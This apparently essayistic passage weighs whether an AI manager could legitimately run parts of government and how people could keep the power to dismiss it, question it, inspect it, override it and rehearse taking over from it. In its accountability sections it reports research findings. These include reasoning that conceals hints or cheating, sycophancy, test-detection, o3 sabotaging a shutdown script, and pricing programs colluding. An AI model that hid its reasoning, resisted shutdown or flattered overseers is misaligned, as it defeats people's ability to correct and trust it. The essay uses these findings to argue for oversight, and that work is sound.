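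Estlund thinks an expert can claim authority only on grounds that every reasonable citizen could accept. Some reasonable citizens will doubt that economists, for example, are the right people to rule, even if the economists do know best. But he also argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a government needs a procedure that does better than chance, so a coin toss wouldn't be enough, even though it treats everyone fairly.

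The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected Estlund of arguing in a circle, because his argument depends on whose objections count as reasonable. This criticism would become stronger as an AI's record improved, since a citizen who still doubted the AI's competence after thirty excellent years might seem stubborn rather than reasonable.

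Estlund has asked whether a large enough "competence gap" could justify rule by those who know better, as it justifies parents' authority over children. The gap between a very capable AI and an adult might be wider than the gap between an adult and a child. But parents lose their authority when the child grows up, and a court can remove it sooner if they abuse it, so the comparison does little to justify a manager that nobody can ever dismiss.

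In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff makes the more practical argument that following an expert helps only if it is easier to find the right expert and understand the instructions than to work out the answer yourself. In politics it usually isn't, because people with different values trust different experts. This argument may be weaker against AI, because an AI with an outstanding public record might be easier to identify than a human expert.

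Thomas Christiano argues from equality in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He starts from the fact that people who share a society must live under common rules on matters such as property and taxes. They disagree about which rules treat everyone equally, and each tends to see justice in a way that suits their own interests and experience. Everyone can see that an equal vote is equal, but if one group decides for the rest, the others can't see that it has given their interests equal weight.

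An AI with no property or children to favour would avoid one source of bias that worries Christiano. It would still have to choose among disputed ideas of equal treatment, and the people it overruled would have to trust that it was being fair. Christiano's argument also doesn't excuse what happens to the Catholics in Arneson's example, because he thinks a majority exceeds its authority when it denies a minority basic rights or an equal say.

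People find it harder to trust decisions when they cannot follow the reasoning. In *The threat of algocracy*, Danaher (2016) applies Estlund's worry about experts to "algocracy", his word for a system in which algorithms structure public decisions. He fears that algorithms will leave people less able to take part in those decisions or understand them, making even good decisions less legitimate. People could resist by limiting the use of algorithms, but they would lose the benefits. They could also accommodate algorithms, for instance by enhancing human abilities. Danaher expects neither response to work without endangering other things people value.

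People already obey many rules they don't fully understand, such as safety standards for aircraft. But engineers outside the agency that wrote those standards can check them and object. The threat Danaher describes is greatest when nobody can check an AI's decisions or object to them in this way. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) connects this to John Rawls's view that governments must justify their use of power with reasons open to all citizens. If an AI cannot give such reasons, better outcomes do not settle whether it has the right to govern.

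### Getting rid of bad rulers

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that political theory should ask how to set up the state so that people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed, rather than who should rule, which it had been asking since Plato. He restated this in an article for *The Economist*, *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988). Nobody can certify in advance that a ruler is good, or will stay good, so it matters most that people can remove a ruler they have misjudged.

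Popper preferred ballots because they can remove a government peacefully, and he would accept any other method that did this as well. His argument therefore doesn't assume that voting has value in itself or that voters are wise. In *Power, not Wisdom*, Samuel Bagg also defends democracy by its results without relying on voters' knowledge. Someone who judges political systems only by their results can therefore accept Popper's argument, and its strength then depends on how likely the manager is to go wrong and how much harm it would do.

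Suppose that in the country where the AI would save 9,000 lives a year, voters sometimes dismiss it by mistake, so that elected governments are in charge for one year in ten. The power to dismiss it then leads to an average of 900 more deaths a year. Suppose also that an AI that went wrong would cause 90,000 deaths a year if nobody could remove it, but that voters who could dismiss it would do so promptly. The power is then worth having if the chance that the AI has gone wrong is more than about 1 per cent.

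Even a very low yearly risk builds up when nobody can replace a manager that has gone bad. If the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong each year, the chance that it has gone wrong is about 1 per cent after ten years and almost 10 per cent after a century.

To be 95 per cent confident that the AI's yearly risk of failure was below 1 in 1,000, people would have to watch it for about 3,000 years without a failure. They could instead watch copies in 100 countries for 30 years, but the copies might share a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions. The AI's behaviour while people could still dismiss it may also be a poor guide to how it would behave once they couldn't.

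Other evidence, such as an understanding of how the AI works inside, might shorten the wait. This evidence would weaken the case for keeping the power to dismiss the AI more slowly than the case for using it, because people who had good reason to trust the AI would seldom dismiss it. A country that feared a hasty mistake could require two votes a year apart. This would reduce its losses from wrongful dismissals but would also delay the removal of an AI that had gone wrong.

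### Could people agree to give up the power for good?

Perhaps a manager that people could not dismiss would be acceptable if they had freely chosen it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered the closest case in private life, a person who sells himself into slavery. He argued that the law should not enforce the sale, because we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom and this choice would end it. Robert Nozick disagreed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), writing that a free society would allow such a sale.

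Even if Nozick is right, the contract binds only the person who signs it. If 90 per cent of voters chose an irrevocable AI manager, the other 10 per cent would have to live under it too. A majority also binds the minority in an ordinary election, but the losers can try again in a few years.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) holds that legitimate authority depends on conditional authorisation, such as an election. It warns that deference to an AI could become unconditional even if no one formally surrendered power, "for who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?"

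People sometimes give up control for good reasons. A patient can't dismiss the surgeon while under anaesthetic, but the anaesthetic wears off. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and they untied him once the ship had passed. These examples support handing over power only for a limited time and purpose.

Later generations are a harder problem, because they cannot consent at all. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years.

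In 1661, Denmark's nobles, clergy and townspeople signed a document that gave King Frederick III and his heirs absolute power. The King's Law of 1665 then voided any promise by a later king to limit that power. Later generations had never agreed to this, but they had to wait until 1848 for a king, Frederick VII, who was willing to give up absolute rule. A benevolent AI might also give up its power, but people would be relying on its goodwill.

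An AI manager that could not be dismissed would take away later voters' power to replace their government, and leave them less able to repair any other damage they had inherited. Defenders of irrevocable delegation can point out that nobody chooses the constitution they are born under, and that every generation does things the next cannot undo, such as burning oil. Some constitutions also forbid certain changes. Germany's protects human dignity and the basic principles of democracy from any amendment, but that rule preserves later voters' power to replace their government.

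### What people say they want

Surveys give mixed evidence on how willing people are to let AI make public decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58 per cent of participants in its 2025 surveys trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives. When the project asked people whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, 37 per cent said it could.

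The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which draws on about 4,000 participants over four rounds, attributed this opinion to "the global public", but only a minority, 37 per cent, held it. In a later round, with 1,103 participants from 69 countries, the project found a strong preference for AI that helps people make their own informed choices.

Americans seem more doubtful when the question is about ethics. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens between 31 March and 2 April how much they trusted AI to "make ethical decisions". Five per cent answered "a great deal", 18 per cent "a fair amount", 28 per cent "not much" and 36 per cent "not at all". They trusted it somewhat more to "make unbiased decisions", with 32 per cent choosing one of the two favourable answers.

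Before today's chatbots existed, a quarter of Europeans in one survey preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes more recent evidence from Britain and Japan, which suggests that people accept AI as a tool for members of parliament but strongly resist letting it decide in their place.

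The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* uses a more concrete question from 2025, which asked how likely government agencies were to meet six expectations when using AI, such as cutting costs and protecting personal information. Most respondents were sceptical.

These answers reflect opinions of politicians as much as opinions of AI. Someone who trusts a chatbot more than a member of parliament can stop using the chatbot at any time. The questions about who would decide better also include nothing about whether anyone could remove the AI, so choosing the AI is not consent to a manager that people could not dismiss.

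### Where the views part

The disagreement depends partly on how certain people can be that the AI is benevolent and will stay so. If they were completely certain, Popper's argument would no longer apply, and Arneson would have little reason to insist on a power to dismiss a manager that did better than any alternative. As long as some doubt remains, an instrumentalist has the same reason as Popper to keep that power, and may have to accept somewhat worse policy in ordinary years to keep it.

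Even complete certainty would not resolve the other disagreement. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates objections to expert rule that depend on its consequences from those that don't, and the objection to domination is of the second kind. Pettit would still object to an AI manager that never made a mistake, because people would live well only with its permission. Christiano would object that they had no equal say in the rules they lived under.

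Neither objection establishes how much people should give up to keep self-government. Someone who values self-government for its own sake might accept slightly slower growth to keep it, but not 9,000 deaths a year. An instrumentalist would not accept even slower growth, unless losing the vote made people's lives worse in some other way.

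## Would the tools that hold officials to account work on an AI?

Legislatures developed their accountability tools for people, who worry about their careers and remember what they decided last time. An AI manager would have no career, and its operators could wipe its memory and make it decide the same case again. Some of the tools would therefore become less effective, but others might work better on an AI than they do on officials.

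### The mandate and the reasons

A short mandate is enough for a central banker because the banker and the legislators share many unwritten rules. No law has to forbid the banker from reaching 2 per cent inflation by bribing the statistics office. An AI trained on human writing would know most of these rules too, but different systems can interpret the same text differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve leading AI models more than 300,000 requests in which two legitimate values conflicted, such as fairness and business success. The models' responses diverged sharply on more than 70,000 of them, often because the developers' written rules contradicted themselves or didn't settle the case.

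A parliament could use the same method before voting on a mandate, by having the AI apply the draft to thousands of imaginary years with droughts, bank runs and oil crises. The parliament could then rewrite the clauses that led to bad results. Legislatures can't test a human governor this way. But the trials would reveal only what somebody recognised as a problem, so the mandate would still need regular revision.

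Officials also have to give reasons, though people are poor judges of why they did something. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A governor's reasons are still useful because a parliament can compare them with the minutes, votes and forecasts.

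Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far that reasoning can be trusted. They added hints to test questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

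Those models are old now, and they could use the hints without much reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in the same year that models struggled to hide what they were doing when a task was hard enough to need step-by-step work. In December of that year, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A national fuel plan would take a lot of reasoning, so the AI's written reasoning would probably be better evidence than the tests with the Stanford hints suggest. Evaluators already use this kind of evidence. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four large developers gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models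 have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

A parliament could spoil this evidence by rewarding explanations it liked. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. When they penalised these statements during training, the model kept cheating but mostly stopped writing about it.

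Rerunning the decision is a better test. If an AI refuses a town a clinic and cites its small population, inspectors can double the population in the data and run the system again. If the answer stays the same, the population wasn't the deciding reason. This works only if the operator keeps the exact version of the AI and all the data it used, which the law would have to require. Mustacchi proposes a similar record for central banks that would show what an AI system produced, who reviewed it, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it.

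### Questioning

A hearing puts pressure on officials because they have to answer on the spot, in public, and a colleague may contradict them. An AI manager could take questions from every citizen at any hour. It could also set out what central bankers call a reaction function, a description of what it would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. Beth Hammack, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, regards explaining the Fed's moves as a form of accountability, and distinguishes setting out a reaction function from giving guidance about future rates, according to Central Banking's *Hammack* (2026). A committee could check an AI's reaction function by giving the AI one of the hypothetical cases and seeing what it decided.

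However, chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking. Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that five leading AI assistants often abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it. A left-wing and a right-wing member of parliament might each leave a hearing believing that the AI shared their view. The committee's staff could guard against this by asking each question several times, from opposite political positions, and publishing the answers side by side.

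The committee would also need a human witness, because an AI can describe a decision but can't promise that the ministry will behave differently next year, or feel ashamed if the ministry fails to change.

### Inspectors in the building

Large American banks have government examiners who work in their offices all year. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared the team to these examiners. The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

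That month, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto it or redact any part, though Anthropic made no redactions. The review relied entirely on the company's internal report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers could accept Anthropic's conclusion without being able to confirm that its safeguards worked.

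In November, with much better access than before, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Everyone else therefore has to take much of what METR learned on trust. METR was still free to disagree with the company in public, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

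Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke, and because its staff are too close to people at AI companies. Bank examiners have powers that a bank cannot revoke, but even those powers do little if nobody uses them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings against it and had not made it fix the problems in time.

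Paying for inspection is another difficulty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators, and no standard for what they may see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and an inspector with a second business to protect may hesitate to give bad news. In 2000, the year before its accounting fraud came to light, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services.

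Inspectors of an AI manager would therefore need a law that guaranteed their access, budget and right to publish, and a parliamentary committee that had to respond to their findings by a deadline. They would also have to allow for AI models that detect tests and behave differently in them. *Agents of change*, by the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026), raises this problem.

### Sanctions

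The threat of a sanction affects officials before anything goes wrong. A governor who could lose a good salary and a reputation has a reason to check the forecast again. An AI has no salary or reputation to lose, so the threat would have to apply to the people who build and operate it. Wozniak (2026), in *From the director*, recalls a leading figure in architecture who said that architects are accountable for the safety of their designs, and who expected that accountability to stay with people as AI takes on more of the design. Ireland's central bank governor, Gabriel Makhlouf, wants bank directors to understand the limits of AI and keep responsibility for decisions clear, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Governor Urges Clear Accountability as Banks Weigh AI* (2026).

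Economic mistakes can cost more than anyone could pay, unlike a collapsed roof, which an architect can insure against. Losing 1 per cent of a year's output would cost Britain about £30 billion. A developer liable for that much would have a strong reason to hide faults, or to train the AI to avoid whichever harms are easiest to prove in court. Smaller penalties for concealing faults, such as losing a year's fee, would probably do more good than ruinous penalties for bad results.

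The operators could also retrain the AI, which corrects every copy at once, whereas dismissing one careless official leaves the others as they were. But retraining can have strange side effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave some harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Parliament would therefore need to have a retrained AI tested again from the beginning. Limiting the AI's powers is easier to check than retraining it. If an AI that can approve projects of up to £10 million makes a run of bad choices, parliament can lower its limit to £1 million until its record improves.

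### Dismissal and override

A deputy can take over from a dismissed governor the next morning. Technicians could install a replacement AI almost as quickly, but nobody would know how well it managed the economy. It would first have to run alongside the old one for months, making decisions that nobody carried out, so that people could compare the two. A country would therefore need to have a tested replacement ready before it decided to remove the AI in charge.

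It would also need to own the records and the connections to other systems. In 2019, an English judge found that Horizon, the accounting software Fujitsu ran for Britain's Post Office, had faults that could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of innocent branch managers over such shortfalls. In 2025, it was still paying Fujitsu to run Horizon because its attempts to build a replacement had gone badly.

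The AI might also resist being switched off. In tests that Palisade Research ran in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. Even a benevolent AI would have a reason to resist if it expected its successor to do harm. The off switch therefore has to be somewhere the AI cannot reach.

Elected governments can override a central bank's decisions because the bank makes only a few big ones a year. If an AI manager made a million decisions a day and an official needed ten minutes to review each one, the government would need more than 20,000 officials reviewing them full-time. Breeden thinks relying on a person to approve everything AI agents do in finance is "unlikely to be realistic", and suggests exploring kill switches that could halt trading across a whole market.

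Stopping an AI manager could do more harm than stopping a stock market for an hour. If a ministry switched off the system that distributes heating oil in January, people would go cold unless somebody had already decided what would happen next. The law could keep the last approved plan in force for a fixed period, such as two weeks. Ministers should also have to use the override in public and for a limited time, as in Britain and New Zealand. If they could quietly change an AI's instructions before an election, people would not trust it to keep inflation low.

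### AI and the interest rate

Interest-rate decisions best show how these tools would work together, because AI already helps to prepare them. The European Central Bank has used a machine-learning model for this since the end of 2022, as Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*. The model uses many decision trees to sort past data on 60 variables, such as wages and firms' pricing plans, and then gives a likely range for future inflation. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, most or all of that range lay above the official projection for core inflation, which leaves out energy and food. Core inflation was then 0.2 percentage points above the projection.

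That is a useful warning, though it comes from a single year and from economists judging their own tool. The model can also indicate which variables are driving the risk, and this matters to anyone who has to defend a decision. According to a note by the Central Bank of Ireland, understanding why a forecast has changed is often almost as important in policymaking as the forecast itself. But the European model estimates only where inflation is heading, and people still decide how much unemployment to accept to bring it down.

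Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) simulated a whole committee in *FedSight AI*. They gave an OpenAI model five roles: an analyst who read the odds in financial markets, an economist who proposed three options, and three members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee who debated and voted. The best version matched the real decision at 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024. At the other meeting, it got the direction right but the size wrong by a quarter of a percentage point.

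The Fed left interest rates unchanged at nine of the 16 meetings, so a program that always predicted no change would have scored 56 per cent. The simulation also used the real policymakers' published rate forecasts and the market odds from two days before each meeting, by which time traders have usually worked out what the Fed will do. The language model's training data may also have included information about some of the decisions. Hou and colleagues argue that the results are better explained by the model's reasoning from current data than by memory, but they accept that 16 meetings is a small test.

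Even a perfect record of predicting the Fed's decisions would not show that an AI could set rates well. The Fed left its rate near zero at all eight scheduled meetings in 2021, while inflation rose above 5 per cent. A program that set rates by predicting those decisions correctly would have repeated the Fed's mistake. If it replaced the committee, it would also lose its best information, because there would be no policymakers' forecasts to use and traders would be betting on the program's own decisions.

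To judge whether a rate was right, economists have to estimate what would have happened at a different one. Past data are an uncertain guide. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when they learn that government policy has changed, so the old patterns may not last.

A published rule gives outsiders something to compare a decision with. John Taylor proposed a well-known one in 1993:

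$$i = 2 + \pi + 0.5\,(\pi - 2) + 0.5\,g$$

Here *i* is the interest rate, π is inflation and *g* is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. With inflation at 5 per cent and output at its normal level, the rule gives a rate of 8.5 per cent. Few central bankers would have raised rates that far that quickly in 2021, but Congress could reasonably have asked the Fed to explain a gap of more than eight points. In 2015, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made the Fed explain how its decisions differed from such a rule, but the Senate did not pass it.

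Central bankers want people to keep making the decisions on interest rates. In 2024, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, advised them to use AI for forecasting but not to let it replace people in setting rates. "We like to hold humans accountable", said Cecilia Skingsley, one of its senior officials, as quoted by Jones in *Central banks must prepare for profound impact of AI, BIS says*. She also said that AI models were untested and could produce made-up information. Piero Cipollone, of the European Central Bank's board, agreed that judgement, responsibility and decisions should stay with people, according to Vanderhulst in *Piero Cipollone believes that AI presents both potential and risks for economy*. In September 2026, Hernández de Cos, the head of the Bank for International Settlements, said in *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial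 stability* that AI does not change central banks' mandate but makes the economy harder to read, which makes good judgement more valuable.

Officials have an interest in keeping their jobs, and outsiders have begun to disagree with them. In November 2026, the writer Sebastian Mallaby argued in the New York Times that "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come" and proposed calling it Milton, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve*. The economist Milton Friedman had long wanted a fixed rule for the money supply to replace the Fed's judgement.

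Skingsley's worry about reliability will weaken as AI improves, but her point about accountability will still hold. Human control also has unusually little downside here, because the Fed's committee normally meets only eight times a year and would save very little time by using an AI that could decide in a second. A central bank could publish an AI's recommendation after each meeting and require the committee to explain any departure from it. But a member who rejected the AI's advice and turned out to be wrong would look foolish, while one who was wrong after following it would have an excuse. Members should therefore record their own views before they see the recommendation.

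### Which jobs to hand over

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out principles for such choices, though he was writing about independent agencies, not AI. He argues that a legislature should put a policy out of politicians' daily reach only if it can state the goal clearly, the public's wishes are fairly settled, and politicians could not otherwise keep their promises. The agency's tools must be likely to work, and outside experts must be able to judge them. The agency should not have to make big choices about who gets what or about society's values. The legislature must be able to oversee it, and society must be able to reward the agency's leaders with esteem.

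The last of these doesn't work on an AI. Tucker expects central bankers to keep inflation low partly because they want people to remember them for it. A developer might care about its reputation in a similar way, but it would also care about sales.

The table applies the other principles to four tasks, and adds how quickly people would have to take over if the AI failed.

| Task | Can the legislature state the goal? | Would politicians be tempted to break a promise? | Does it decide who gains and who loses? | Time for people to take over |
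|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interest rates** | Yes, as an inflation target | Yes, especially before elections | Partly | Weeks |
| **Grid balancing** | Yes, as steady power at the lowest cost | Rarely | Mainly in a shortage | Seconds to minutes |
| **Public investment** | Only in part | Yes, to favour some districts | Yes | Months |
| **Income distribution** | Only by settling the dispute itself | Yes | Entirely | Until the next payment |

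Setting interest rates passes most of Tucker's tests, which is unsurprising, since he helped to set rates himself. Grid balancing also does well, but politicians have little reason to interfere with it, so it doesn't need independence from them. An AI could balance the grid under a regulator that was free to change its instructions at any time. Tucker's principles are about when to make a task independent of politicians, which is a separate question from when to give it to a machine.

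Balancing a power grid involves political choices when there isn't enough electricity for everyone. When extreme cold hit Texas in February 2021, the grid operator ordered power cuts that affected more than four million homes and businesses. The grid had come within about five minutes of a collapse that could have lasted weeks. Some of the cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse. An AI might have chosen better, but the state's elected representatives should decide beforehand whether hospitals, gas facilities or homes keep their power longest.

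Public investment mostly fails because the goals conflict and every choice has losers. The United States partly solved this problem for military bases, whose closure members of Congress had blocked to protect jobs in their districts. From 1988, independent commissions drew up lists of bases to close, and Congress could reject a whole list but not change it. Five rounds closed more than 350 sites. An AI could propose a package of railways and clinics in the same way, though whoever writes a take-it-or-leave-it list has great power over the result. The American commissions held public hearings, and Congress could question the people who served on them.

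Distributing income fails the test completely, because the task is to choose who gets what. An AI could forecast how a benefit would affect poverty and calculate each person's payment. But the legislature should set the rates, and people should be able to appeal to someone with the power to change the result.

### Further safeguards

A sunset clause would end an AI's authority on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed it. Colorado passed the first American sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and dozens of states copied it. Several later gave it up because reviewing the agencies took a lot of work and led to few closures. A deadline can also let a minority block a renewal that most legislators support. The authority of the Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, lapsed for five months in 2015 because party leaders refused to hold a vote. When the bank's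 supporters forced one, the House backed it by 313 to 118.

If an AI ran everything, a legislature would never dare to let the AI's authority lapse. The legislature could avoid this problem by making different powers expire in different years, so that it could refuse to renew one without putting the rest at risk. Each law granting a power would also name the people or the rival system that would take over.

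Having several competing AI managers would make each one easier to replace, and people could learn from their disagreements. Suppose three AIs each get 10 per cent of decisions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If half of each AI's mistakes come from a flaw all three share, a majority will be wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 programs, written separately by students to do the same job, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. AI models trained on similar data have the same weakness. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

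Competing systems may also act alike or learn to cooperate against the public. Breeden warns that AI traders responding alike to the same event could make a crisis worse, and the Bank of England and other institutions are running simulations to find out which designs cause this. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs in a simulated market could learn to keep prices high without communicating. A legislature would need to choose systems from different developers, with different data, and pay for all of them.

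Leaving some markets and regions outside the AI's control would give people something to compare its results with and preserve local skills. The comparison would mean little if only rich regions stayed out, so the legislature could choose the regions by lottery. Mexico did something similar in 1998, when it brought an anti-poverty programme to 320 randomly chosen villages first and made 186 others wait. The results helped the programme survive a change of government in 2000. People in the excluded regions might reasonably complain if the AI was doing better elsewhere, so the arrangement would need an end date or compensation.

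A drill is the surest way to find out whether people could take over from an AI. Until February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania belonged to an electricity grid that Moscow controlled. Lithuania had practised in April 2023 by running its grid alone for about ten hours. When the three countries disconnected, they ran their grids without outside support for about a day before joining the continental European grid. The switch went smoothly, but it had taken years of preparation and about €1.6 billion of investment.

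Drills take staff time, and people will probably do the job worse than the AI while they practise. They may also practise for the wrong conditions. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people usually have to take over from a machine when something unusual has happened, which is when the job is hardest. A drill on a mild spring day would show little about how people would handle a fuel shortage in January. The organisers could rehearse the harder cases in a simulator and keep the live drills short. Breeden asks whether banks need a similar backup, so that one institution could take over another's basic functions, as in a scheme that Ukraine launched in 2022.

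A legislature could also require that people hold a minimum share of the votes in important decisions. This would prevent the AI from forming a majority alone, but it would not make anyone think independently. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that such policies require. In Michigan, officials took part in thousands of the fraud findings that the unemployment agency later reversed.

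Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by sometimes adding a fake image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag and recording whether the screener notices. Inspectors could test the people who review an AI manager's proposals in the same way, by planting errors in some of them, with a safeguard to stop anyone from carrying out the altered proposals. Parliament could then publish how many errors the reviewers caught, and give them more time or fewer cases if they caught too few.
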